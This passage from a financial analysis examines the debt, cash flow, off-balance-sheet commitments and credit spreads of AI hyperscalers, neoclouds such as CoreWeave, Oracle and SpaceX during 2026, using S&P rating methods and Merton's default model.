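|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $42.3bn | $32.8bn |
| Capital expenditure | $51.4bn | $34.9bn |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1bn | −$2.1bn |
| Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow | 121% | 106% |
| Operating cash flow, January to September | $127.1bn | $96.9bn |

Alphabet's shortfall was partly due to timing. Unpaid customer bills, unsold inventory and similar items tied up $17.4 billion of cash during the quarter. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. Inventory had grown from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion, perhaps because Alphabet now sells its own AI chips to other companies as complete systems. Alphabet will recover some of this cash when customers pay, but it can't count on recovering all of it because a growing chip business will need more inventory.

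The gap was also about to widen. Alphabet had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. If operating cash flow stayed at $42.3 billion, the shortfall would be between $21 billion and $31 billion in three months. According to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), capital expenditure should reach $300 billion in 2027. Alphabet's operating cash flow over the past four quarters was about $180 billion. Even if it grows by 13%, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it will fall almost $100 billion short of that spending.

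Alphabet was raising money well before it needed it. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, more than four times the quarter's shortfall. It had announced $84.8 billion of share sales in June, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. A company that borrows early pays interest on idle cash, but it is safer if lenders later become reluctant.

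Meta's operating profit fell 37% from a year earlier to $13 billion because of a $9.9 billion charge for settling lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, it would have risen to $22.9 billion. Operating cash flow rose slightly from the second quarter, which suggests that Meta had not yet paid much of the settlement. If so, the payments will reduce its cash flow later.

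### How heavy the debt was

Lenders usually compare a company's debt with its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of past purchases over several years, which reduces profit without using cash in the current year. EBITDA therefore roughly measures the cash the business could put towards its debts if it stopped investing.

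Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $49 billion at the start of 2026 to about $126 billion after a bond sale in August. Its third-quarter operating profit was $40.6 billion. Adding back $8.4 billion in depreciation of property and equipment gives $49 billion, or $196 billion a year at that rate. The debt was about 0.64 times these annual earnings before depreciation, while many investment-grade companies owe two or three times theirs.

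A second measure is interest cover, or operating profit divided by interest. Meta (2026) reported long-term debt of $83.7 billion at the end of June. If it pays 5.5% on average, its interest bill is $4.6 billion a year. Its operating profit without the settlement was running at about $92 billion a year, or about 20 times that interest. Meta also reported $90.3 billion of cash and securities at the end of June, enough to repay all its long-term debt.

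But the four companies differ a good deal. 鲍's *Apollo警告：云计算巨头信用风险悄然攀升，与银行的CDS利差从零走阔至60基点* ("Apollo warns that cloud giants' credit risk is quietly rising") gives forecasts from the data company FactSet of each company's debt relative to its shareholders' equity, which is the value of its assets minus everything it owes.

| Company | S&P rating at the end of 2025 | Debt as a share of equity | Expected free cash flow |
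|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | 7% | $33.4bn |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 13% | −$25.7bn |
| Amazon | AA | 23% | −$30.0bn |
| Meta | AA- | 34% | −$25.7bn |

The free cash flow figures for Alphabet and Meta are identical, so one may be a mistake. Either way, only Microsoft could expect to pay for its own data centres.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thought investors had started to worry about the companies themselves. In October 2025 credit default swaps cost about the same for hyperscalers as for banks. By September 2026 the price for hyperscalers had risen to about 100 basis points, while the price for banks stayed near 40. A price of about 100 basis points covers a default rate of 1.7% a year if lenders recover 40% of their money.

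Some of this demand might have come from banks protecting themselves while they sold the hyperscalers' new bonds. Slok rejected that explanation because banks issue even more investment-grade bonds, so swaps on their debt should have become more expensive too. But bank bonds were nothing new, whereas the hyperscalers' sales had surged. Anyone who suddenly held a lot of Meta's debt had a reason to buy protection against a Meta default, but not against a bank's. The higher price is a sign of greater worry, but it probably overstates the chance of default.

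### Room for another $1.5 trillion

At the start of September, Stephanie Aliaga, a market strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, argued that the six largest hyperscalers owed much less relative to their earnings than other investment-grade companies. JPMorgan estimated that they could comfortably add about $1.5 trillion of debt, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元 小摩：债市有能力消化发债潮、科技巨头仍可加杠杆* (2026).

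She was also confident because operating cash flow roughly covered capital expenditure, and because the value of contracts that customers had signed with the three largest companies was growing faster than that expenditure. She thought it reasonable to borrow for data centres that would be in use for five or ten years or longer. She expected that spending would eventually slow and that free cash flow would then recover.

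At 6.5%, interest on another $1.5 trillion would be $97.5 billion a year. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* reports that the companies' operating cash flow is $600 billion and that analysts expect it to reach $2 trillion. The new interest would take about 16% of the lower figure and 5% of the higher one. If the companies also repaid the debt in equal parts over ten years, the first year's payments would total $247.5 billion, or 41% of the lower cash flow and 12% of the higher one.

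The companies' existing cash flow would be enough to service the debt if they built much less. Slok argued that the credit case depends on cash flow more than tripling. His argument is too strong for their existing debts, which are small compared with their earnings, but it is much more convincing for the debts they would take on if they built everything analysts expect.

Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* puts expected capital expenditure at about $1 trillion in 2026 and roughly $2 trillion by 2030. If cash flow also reaches $2 trillion in 2030, and each grows by a constant amount every year from 2026, the companies would spend $7.5 trillion over the five years and take in $6.5 trillion. They would need another $1 trillion, plus whatever they pay in dividends, which fits within Aliaga's $1.5 trillion.

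Cash flow would have to rise by 35% a year to grow that much in four years. If it grew by 13% instead, as Alphabet's did, it would total only $3.9 trillion over the same five years. The gap would be $3.6 trillion, more than twice what Aliaga thought the companies could borrow comfortably. In practice they would cut their spending long before the gap became that large, but even growth well above 13% could leave them short of money for their plans.

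The comparison is rough because the forecasts may not cover exactly the same companies, and they change quickly. In September 2025 analysts expected five hyperscalers to spend $495 billion in 2027. A year later they expected $1,131 billion (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026, *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*). Over the same period, the forecast for 2026 rose from $465 billion to $892 billion. Cash flow is near $600 billion, so Aliaga's statement that it roughly covers capital expenditure no longer holds.

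Forecasts for different industries may also be incompatible, because stock analysts usually follow a single sector. Apollo's *Tech's Trillion-Dollar Internal Inconsistency* points out that their numbers don't fit together when added up. One analyst might expect a cloud company to save money on chips while another expects the chipmaker to sell it more of them. A forecast of $2 trillion in cash flow could therefore be impossible for the companies together, even if it is consistent with each analyst's view of one company.

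### Obligations outside the accounts

If cash flow fell short of expectations, the companies could protect themselves by building less, but they had already signed contracts for much of the work. A company's recorded debt includes only a small part of what it has promised to pay.

Under US accounting rules, a company that rents a building for several years has to record the future rent as a liability, but only from the day it can start using the building. If Alphabet signs a 15-year lease on a data centre that will take two years to build, the lease appears in the notes to its accounts during those two years but not in its liabilities. Alphabet had $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

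Meta kept more of the cost of Hyperion, a very large data centre in Louisiana, out of its own debt by moving the unfinished site into a joint venture in October 2025. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% and Meta kept 20%. A separate company, Beignet Investor, sold about $27 billion of bonds to pay for most of the construction. Meta agreed to rent the whole site once it was ready, and the bondholders expect to be repaid from that rent by 2049.

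Meta does not control the venture, so it does not include the $27 billion in its own debt. Even after the lease starts, Meta may have to record only a few years' rent, because the first term lasts four years and Meta can then choose whether to renew. Lenders would not rely on a four-year lease for a loan lasting more than twenty years, so Meta also promised to compensate the venture, up to a limit, if Meta left within the first 16 years and the site had lost too much value. Meta has to record that promise as a liability only if it will probably have to pay.

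Lenders still treated the bonds as close to Meta's own debt. S&P rated them A+, one step below Meta. But their spread was about 225 basis points, compared with 98 on the 30-year bonds Meta sold in its own name the same month. On $27 billion, the difference is about $340 million a year, which Meta will in effect pay through its rent. In return, Meta can leave the site early, and its accounts show less debt.

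Purchase commitments are much larger than leases. Alphabet had signed contracts, some running beyond 2031, to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other things. That is more than five years of its current operating cash flow. None of it counts as debt, because Alphabet owes nothing until the supplier delivers. The money will also buy something useful, which repaying a loan does not. But in an AI slump, Alphabet would have to take chips it did not need and could resell only at a low price, or pay its suppliers to release it from the contracts.

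Customers had signed contracts worth $567.7 billion with Alphabet, about 61% of what Alphabet itself had agreed to buy. These orders reassured Aliaga, but they depend on the customers being able to pay, and some of those customers depend on the AI boom themselves. The AI developer Anthropic alone had agreed to buy more than $175 billion of computing from cloud companies. Alphabet's $567.7 billion also included $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

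Alphabet had also promised up to $98.5 billion in support for other companies' data centres and power equipment. For example, it might have to pay a data centre's rent if the tenant could not. Such guarantees cost little while AI companies do well, but if those companies failed, many guarantees would fall due at once, just when Alphabet's own cloud business was likely to be losing customers.

EconoTimes reported that the Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debts and contracts outside their accounts. Federal Reserve data show over $1 trillion of leases that have yet to begin and over $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. The Bank of England also warned that joint ventures and circular financing make it hard to see who would bear the losses.

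The $4 trillion is nearly seven times the companies' $600 billion of operating cash flow. Most of it is future spending, much of which is already in the capital expenditure forecasts, so it shouldn't all be treated as debt. The central banks also generally add up future payments without discounting them to their present value. At a rate of 6.5%, a payment of $10 billion due in ten years is worth $5.3 billion today. The total does show that the companies can't simply stop spending if their cash flow falls short.

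### Why a downgrade is likelier than a default

Meta's commitments grew from about $700 billion in July to $825 billion in October, an increase almost as large as a year of its operating cash flow. In the same quarterly filing, Meta said it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting that autumn, 杨宸 reported. It wanted to secure the money before its competitors used up the available sources, and it described financing conditions as increasingly difficult.

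Meta planned to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than it needed in October. Its operating cash flow was running at about $129 billion a year, and it expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, plus a little over $5 billion on dividends. That left a shortfall of only roughly $20 billion, so Meta must have been preparing for much higher spending in later years.

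S&P's published method can be used to estimate how this would affect Meta's rating. S&P compares debt with *funds from operations*, which is close to operating cash flow before changes in inventory and unpaid bills. When these funds are more than 60% of debt, S&P considers the debt burden minimal, and a company with an excellent business starts at AAA or AA+. The starting rating for such a company is AA between 45% and 60%, A+ or A between 30% and 45%, and A- between 20% and 30%.

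The table shows what would happen if Meta borrowed the money at 7% and its cash flow did not grow. It leaves out Meta's leases, which S&P counts as debt, and its cash, most of which S&P subtracts from debt.

| New borrowing | Total debt | Extra interest per year | Cash flow as a share of debt | Starting rating for an excellent business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $84bn | None | 154% | AAA or AA+ |
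| $100bn | $184bn | $7bn | 67% | AAA or AA+ |
| $200bn | $284bn | $14bn | 41% | A+ or A |
| $300bn | $384bn | $21bn | 28% | A- |

Meta's actual rating would probably be lower than this in each case. The rating was only AA- even when Meta had very little debt, so S&P presumably had doubts about a business that gets nearly all its revenue from advertising. S&P also sets specific conditions for downgrading each company, and these can be stricter than the general method.

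To get back above 60% after borrowing $300 billion, Meta would need its new data centres to bring in another $122 billion of cash flow a year, a return of about 41% on the investment. Few investments return that much, so a downgrade would normally follow such borrowing even if the data centres did fairly well.

Meta would default only after a much larger failure. With $300 billion of new debt and no extra cash flow, it would owe about $26 billion a year in interest. Its operating profit, excluding the settlement, was $92 billion, about three and a half times that amount. It would have trouble paying only if advertising profits collapsed, or if large debts and purchase commitments fell due when nobody would lend to it. Its credit rating would have to fall seven steps from AA- to reach junk.

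S&P's long-run records also show that companies are much more likely to be downgraded than to default. Roughly one in twelve companies rated AA has dropped to a lower grade within a year, while about one in 300 has defaulted within five years. Unlike the hyperscalers, those companies were not all multiplying their debts at the same time, so the records are a better guide to the difference between the two risks than to the size of either one.

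Meta could afford a downgrade. The coupons on its existing bonds would normally stay the same, and an extra half a percentage point on $300 billion of new debt would cost $1.5 billion a year. Lenders would be affected sooner, because the same rise in yield would cut the price of a ten-year bond by about 3.5%. Some of that loss may already have happened, given the wide spreads that some AA-rated borrowers were paying by September.

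Selling shares would protect Meta's credit rating better than selling bonds. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for investment, which would let it raise money without weakening existing voting shareholders' control. To raise $100 billion, it would have to issue 167 million shares at $600 each, or 250 million at $400.

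## How far does the lending depend on high share prices?

Richter thought high share prices made AI borrowers look safer than they were. If lenders relied on those prices, a fall in AI shares should have made it harder for the companies to borrow. AI shares fell a long way in October and November 2026, which gives a rough test of this idea.

### Why a lender looks at the share price

When a company loses value, its shareholders absorb the loss before its lenders do. If a company worth $50 billion owes $30 billion, its shareholders own the other $20 billion. If the business turns out to be worth only $40 billion, they lose $10 billion and the company can still repay its lenders in full. The value of the shares is therefore a rough measure of how much value the company can lose before its lenders lose money.

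How much a high share price protects lenders depends on how much debt the company has relative to the value of its shares. A company like a hyperscaler might have $100 billion of debt and shares worth $2 trillion, while one like a neocloud might have $30 billion of debt and shares worth $20 billion. Debt makes up 4.8% of the large company's total value and 60% of the small one's. If both companies' shares halve, the figures rise to 9.1% and 75%. The large company could then lose about nine-tenths of its remaining value before its lenders lost anything, but the small one could lose only a quarter.

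The small company's shares would also halve after a much smaller percentage loss in the value of its business. Its business would have to lose $10 billion of its $50 billion value, or 20%, while the large company's would have to lose $1 trillion of its $2.1 trillion value, or 48%.

A company with a high share price can also sell new shares to repay its debts. To repay everything, the large company would have to give new shareholders 4.8% of the business before the fall in its shares, or 9.1% after it. The small company would have to give them 60% before the fall, or 75% after it. Few investors would agree to that, particularly if the company's bonds were trading at 80 cents on the dollar, as some of CoreWeave's were. Repaying those bonds in full would give the bondholders a gain of 20 cents on every dollar, at the shareholders' expense.

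### Merton's model

Lenders also use share prices to estimate the chance of default. Many of their methods derive from a model that the economist Robert Merton published in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974). He imagined a company with a single debt due on one date. If the company's assets are worth less than the debt on that date, it defaults and the lenders take the assets. Otherwise, the company repays the lenders and the shareholders keep the rest.

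The shareholders are in the same position as someone with an option to buy the assets for the amount of the debt, who will use it only if the assets are worth more. Merton could therefore value the shares with the mathematics of option pricing, which he had helped to develop. Let V be the value of the assets today, D what the debt would be worth today if repayment were certain, T the number of years until it falls due, and σ the volatility of the assets, meaning the typical size of the yearly swings in their value. The shares are then worth

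E = V·N(d₁) − D·N(d₂)

where

d₁ = ln(V/D)/(σ√T) + σ√T/2

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

N(x) is the probability that a random number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. N(d₂) is the probability that the company repays, so the probability of default is 1 − N(d₂).

Investors can't observe V, the value of the whole business, because they trade only the company's shares and bonds. They can observe E, the market value of the shares, and calculate the V that would produce it. From V they can then calculate the probability of default and the value of the debt, V − E, which gives the spread that lenders should charge.

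The table applies the model to the two companies, assuming their debts fall due in five years and volatility is 30% a year.

| Company | Value of shares | Debt as a share of total value | Chance of default within five years | Fair spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, before the fall | $2tn | 4.8% | 1 in 75,000 | less than 0.1 |
| Large, after the fall | $1tn | 9.1% | 1 in 1,700 | about 0.2 |
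| Small, before the fall | $20bn | 60% | 38% | 270 |
| Small, after the fall | $10bn | 75% | 57% | 510 |

These probabilities are higher than the true ones, because the calculation assumes that the assets grow no faster on average than an investment in Treasuries, so the comparison between the companies is more useful. When its shares halve, the large company becomes more than forty times as likely to default, but the risk is still so small that lenders have almost no reason to charge more. The small company's fair spread rises by 240 basis points. A crash may also lead investors to expect more volatility. If they raised their estimate for the small company to 40%, its fair spread would exceed 850 basis points.

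Richter's complaint matters for lenders to neoclouds, for whom overpriced shares are a serious problem, but not for lenders to companies with as little debt as Alphabet. Suppose the shares of both companies in the model trade at twice what they are really worth. A lender who trusts the market will charge the small company 270 basis points when it should charge 510. The same mistake about the large company costs the lender almost nothing.

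Investors adopted the formula for pricing options within two years of its publication in 1973 but took much longer to make broad practical use of the debt model, according to *Model Mind* (2025), a profile on Merton's website. The debt model makes very simple assumptions and leaves out the danger, greatest for neoclouds, that a company with enough assets to cover its debts will still default because nobody will refinance a maturing bond.

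### Alphabet's fall on 29 October

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years earlier. Associated Press' *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) attributed the fall to weaker growth than analysts had expected and to worries about whether the company's AI spending would pay off. Four in five S&P 500 companies rose that day, so investors were mainly reacting to Alphabet itself.

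Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value, as Miller reported in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (2026). That is almost four times its long-term debt of about $126 billion. But its shares were still worth roughly $3.5 trillion, so debt rose only from about 3.1% to 3.5% of the combined value of its shares and long-term debt. Even if the shares had then lost another 90%, debt would have been only about a quarter of that total.

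Lenders hardly reacted. The spread on US investment-grade bonds was 87 basis points in late October and about 89 on 4 November. In the week after Alphabet's shares fell, the five hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds, by Goldman Sachs's count. Microsoft alone raised more than $25 billion in its first sale of dollar bonds since 2017, 华尔街见闻 reported.

Lenders did ask for slightly higher yields. In early November, AI borrowers had to offer about 18 basis points more on a new bond than their existing bonds yielded, compared with an average of about 8 since the start of 2025. On $67 billion of bonds, an extra 10 basis points costs $67 million a year, which is very little for companies of this size. The fall in Alphabet's shares could explain the increase, but so could the large number of bonds on sale.

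This is strong evidence that the hyperscalers' access to credit did not depend on rising share prices. But the companies may not have been sure this access would last. Goldman Sachs thought they had brought forward some of their 2027 borrowing because they knew lenders might not always be so willing.

A lower share price made it more expensive for Alphabet to raise money from shareholders, because after a fall of 12.6% a company has to issue 14% more shares to raise the same amount. If it borrows instead, its debt rises faster than planned, so a long slump could worry lenders too.

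### The sell-off in November

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its record of 6 October. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared the party would delay data-centre construction, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). An index of chipmakers' shares fell 12%, while Amazon and Alphabet each lost only 2.2%.

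CoreWeave's shares fell 10%, and the price of insuring its debt for five years with credit default swaps reached a record 1,268 basis points. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, that price is enough to cover the losses from a default rate of 21% a year. Swaps on the chipmaker Intel also reached a record, but of only 150 basis points.

Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A Reuters analysis of 110 bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033 found that chipmakers' bonds did not suffer badly, which suggests that not all lenders watched share prices closely. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) gives most of the results, and 中财网 adds the figure for neoclouds.

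| Borrowers | What happened to their shares | Median rise in spread over three months to early December (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds such as CoreWeave | CoreWeave and Nebius fell by half or more between 6 October and 5 November | 557 |
| Data-centre projects | Usually no traded shares | 118 |
| Chipmakers | Fell by about a quarter over October and November | 30 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Alphabet fell 12.6% on 29 October alone | 15 |

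The results are roughly what Merton's model would predict. Neoclouds had large debts compared with the value of their shares, and their spreads rose by more than 500 basis points as their shares halved. In the small-company example, the fair spread rises by almost 600 basis points when the shares halve and volatility goes from 30% to 40%. The example does not use CoreWeave's actual debts, but it shows that spreads can rise this much without lenders panicking.

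Spreads on Oracle's bonds rose by 178 basis points, about twelve times as much as those of the other four hyperscalers. Reuters attributed the difference to Oracle's debts, which are far larger than the cash it generates. Among chipmakers, Broadcom paid the widest spreads because it had guaranteed many of its customers' leases. Lenders seem to have looked at what each company had promised to pay.

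The spreads on data-centre project bonds are harder to explain through share prices. Each project is usually owned by a separate company with no traded shares, yet these spreads widened almost four times as much as those on chipmakers' bonds. The lenders depend on rent from tenants, often under leases that begin only when the building is finished.

High share prices may still matter to these lenders indirectly. A tenant that spends more than it earns has to pay part of its rent with money from new shareholders or lenders. The Straits Times reported that some analysts wondered whether the November sell-off would affect the timing of Anthropic's first public sale of shares. If AI developers could no longer sell shares at high prices, some might struggle to pay for the computing they had ordered, and data centres would lose rent.

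### Which moved first

The hyperscalers' bonds had begun to weaken months before the Nasdaq reached its record. Murugaboopathy (2026) reported in July that the median spread on five- to seven-year bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had risen from 50 basis points in 2025 to 60. The spread on their bonds of more than 20 years had risen from 108.5 to 118. He attributed the increases to the number of new bonds.

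The $27 billion of bonds for Meta's Hyperion data centre also fell early. They sold at 100 cents on the dollar in October 2025 and later passed 109, but had fallen to about 97 by July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. Privorotsky, an analyst at the market newsletter The Market Ear, saw a growing gap between cautious lenders and optimistic shareholders. He warned that hyperscaler shares could fall a good deal if shareholders adopted the lenders' view.

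Spreads widened by 10 basis points while shares went on rising. If lenders had been following the stock market, spreads should have narrowed. The increase is small, though, and is weak evidence that lenders were alarmed. Some shareholders were also worried. Alphabet's shares fell 6.9% in July after it raised its spending plans and reported spending more cash in the quarter than it took in.

For CoreWeave, it is less clear whether share prices or borrowing costs moved first. Phillips and Peck reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (2026) that its borrowing costs had already surged by 15 October. That was nine days after the Nasdaq's record, but the yield on one CoreWeave bond had been rising since July, and investors had worried about the neoclouds' financing since interest rates climbed late in the summer. Lenders probably became worried at least as early as shareholders did.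 On 5 November CoreWeave's shares and the price of its swaps moved on the same day, so daily figures cannot show which moved first.

In November Bank of America found more signs of alarm about AI in credit markets than in the market for share options, where prices rise when traders expect bigger swings in shares. This suggests that lenders were not just following the stock market. But a large supply of new bonds could also explain the gap, because it widens spreads without giving option traders a reason to expect a crash.

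### Why moving together does not prove dependence

Shares and bonds can fall together because the same news is bad for both. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because it expected data centres to be finished late, and its shares fell 14% in a day. The price of its five-year swaps rose to 505 basis points, from below 350 at the start of October, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech's AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). A late data centre brings in less money for both lenders and shareholders, so even a lender who ignored the share price would have wanted a higher yield.

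The elections had a similar effect a year later. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that companies expected to add in the United States in 2028. This gave the owners of unfinished data centres and their lenders reason to worry.

Interest rates also affect both markets. 华尔街见闻 reported in July that the shares of the seven largest US technology companies were closely tied to the ten-year Treasury yield, falling when it rose. A higher Treasury yield also lowers the price of existing bonds. But rising yields cannot explain Alphabet's fall on 29 October, because the ten-year yield fell that day from 5.05% to 4.94%.

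The large volume of new AI debt also raised borrowing costs in 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). This could have happened even if share prices had kept rising.

Borrowing costs can also affect share prices. The Associated Press reported in October that expensive borrowing was putting pressure on future data-centre spending. The prospect of fewer chip orders would explain why chipmakers' shares fell so far while their bonds held up. Shareholders had been counting on sales that customers would borrow to pay for, while the chipmakers' own lenders were still fairly safe.

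The autumn therefore provided clearer evidence against Richter's claim about hyperscalers than for the claim about neoclouds. When Alphabet's shares crashed, lenders kept buying hyperscalers' bonds at almost the same price. CoreWeave's shares and bonds crashed together, but rising interest rates and fear of construction delays could have caused both falls.

With its bonds yielding about 17.5%, CoreWeave said it would avoid expensive unsecured debt and take out cheaper loans secured on Nvidia chips, 中财网 reported. These lenders can seize the chips if CoreWeave defaults, so they rely less on the value of its shares and more on what the chips would sell for. That price would probably be much lower if other neoclouds were selling their chips at the same time.

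## Could the weaker borrowers set off wider losses?

The Straits Times reported that Oracle owed $125 billion in October 2026, almost exactly the same as Alphabet's long-term debt. But S&P rated Alphabet AA+, one step below the top, and Oracle BBB-, one step above junk. If AI lending goes badly wrong, the trouble will probably start at a company like Oracle or CoreWeave, and investors would get little warning of it from an average across all borrowers.

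Much of the reassurance about AI debt relies on such averages. Patterson and Mallaby noted in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* that the biggest technology companies owed far less relative to their earnings than a typical S&P 500 company. Moody's analysts wrote in the summer that credit metrics were "still very strong for most of these companies", according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. But a strong average does not protect investors who lent to a weaker company. CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million in the third quarter and had net interest costs of $846 million, according to 中财网's *Meta合同支撑CoreWeave 45亿贷款测试AI融资能力* (2026). Meta's operating profit, excluding its legal settlement, was about 20 times its interest. The two companies' combined operating profit was more than eleven times their combined interest, although CoreWeave's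 profit covered only about a quarter of its interest.

### Oracle

S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- on 9 July, with a stable outlook, meaning that it did not expect another change soon (Bolsamania, *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura*, 2026). *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) reported that S&P admitted it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest. S&P now expected Oracle to spend about $42 billion more than its business brought in during the financial year to May 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast. If Oracle borrowed all of that, its debt would grow by a third.

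S&P also worried about Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of signed orders. Oracle has committed to long-term payments for buildings and equipment to serve OpenAI. If OpenAI paid late or bought less, Oracle would still owe its landlords and suppliers the full amount.

Construction delays are a smaller version of the same problem, because customers usually start paying only once a site is running. Oracle faced a possible delay at a huge data centre in New Mexico. On $10 billion borrowed at 7%, each month of delay costs $58 million in interest, with no revenue to cover it.

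Oracle could also raise money by selling shares. It sold $20 billion of them in the three months to August, when its free cash flow was minus $5 billion, according to Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*. The proceeds were almost half of the deficit S&P expected for the whole year. Even so, Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argued that Oracle should already have been rated junk.

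Five-year default swaps on Oracle's debt cost 80 basis points in November 2025, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). By July 2026 the price had reached a record 212, so insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds against default cost $212,000 a year. Axios linked the record to cheap Chinese AI models, which might make selling computing less profitable. The price also reflects traders' views of the AI boom as a whole, not just of Oracle. Traders had been using these swaps to bet against the boom, or to protect themselves against its end, since at least November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025).

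### CoreWeave and the 63% figure

CoreWeave's debt more than tripled in a year to about $42.7 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Reuters put the debt at about $50 billion in October, and CNBC put it at more than $51 billion including other obligations. Fitch, Moody's and S&P all rate the company junk. Its main customers are OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

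Lenders were eager in the spring. After Meta added $21 billion to its CoreWeave contract in April, CoreWeave sold more bonds than planned, then another $1 billion the following week without the usual investor presentations, The Information reported. By late November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18%.

CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of signed orders, and its third-quarter revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue grew 42% while its interest bill grew 32%. It had more cash for interest than its $207 million operating profit suggests, because that figure is calculated after depreciation. But it will eventually need much of that cash to replace its chips. In October management said that signed orders could cover the company's debt commitments, although part of that revenue depended on having the capacity and delivering the service,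 according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). But one analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business", according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026).

Mark's *AI credit cracks* (2026), an investment blog post from 15 October, claimed that default swaps implied a 63% chance of default within five years. That figure follows from the price of the swaps, which Reuters, a better source, put at about 1,200 basis points that week, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

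At 1,200 basis points, an investor pays $1.2 million a year to insure $10 million of CoreWeave's debt. If the company defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller of the swap pays out $6 million. The price therefore covers the seller's average losses at a default rate h of 0.12 / 0.6, or 20% a year. If default can happen at any moment, the chance of one within five years is

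1 − e^(−5h) = 1 − e^(−1) = 63%

The yearly formula used for the bonds' five-year default rates, 1 − (1 − h)⁵, would give 67% here. It assumes that the seller collects a full year's payment even in the year of the default, but the buyer stops paying once the company defaults. For safe companies, the two formulas give almost the same answer.

The result also depends on how much lenders would recover. The table uses Reuters's price, the lower price of 1,038 basis points that CNBC reported the same week, the record of 1,314 on 25 November, and Oracle's July record for comparison. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) relayed the CNBC figure.

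| Swap price (basis points) | Chance of default within five years if lenders recover 20% | If they recover 40% | If they recover 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 212 | 12% | 16% | 23% |
| CoreWeave, 1,038 | 48% | 58% | 73% |
| CoreWeave, 1,200 | 53% | 63% | 78% |
| CoreWeave, 1,314 | 56% | 67% | 81% |

A recovery of 20% may be more realistic for CoreWeave's unsecured bonds than the usual 40%, because other lenders have first claim on many of its chips. That would lower the October figure to 53%. All of these figures are probably too high, since sellers of swaps want to be paid more than their average losses. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) also said in March that a higher price need not mean default is near. Even so, Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence told CNBC that a price of 1,000 or more was generally a sign of distress. In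 S&P's long-run records, a little under half of companies rated CCC or lower have defaulted within five years, so a chance of about 50% is high but not absurd.

### SpaceX

SpaceX's lenders do not depend on AI alone, because governments and satellite operators pay the company for rocket launches, and households and businesses pay it for satellite internet. 杨宸 reported that in October SpaceX was trying to raise $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips, in one of the largest debt deals of the AI boom. The lower-rated bonds in the deal were expected to yield about 8.3%. If the whole $40 billion carried that rate, the interest would be about $3.3 billion a year.

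Investors responded to the plan by selling SpaceX's existing bonds, and the price of its default swaps rose to a new high in early October. Later that month the company reported better results than analysts had expected, but the spread on its 2046 bonds still widened by 13 basis points in a day. Those bonds pay a coupon of 6.6%, so borrowing at 8.3% would cost an extra $17 million a year on every $1 billion. SpaceX may be able to afford this because it has other income, but it was seeking to borrow almost as much in one deal as CoreWeave owed in total.

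### How trouble at Oracle could spread

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, worried that trouble with Oracle's debt "could trigger contagion" across AI finance. He described to AFP a hypothetical case in which Oracle "can't pay for something." He also thought a much smaller event, such as a delay to some projects or a moderate slowdown in building, could shock the markets.

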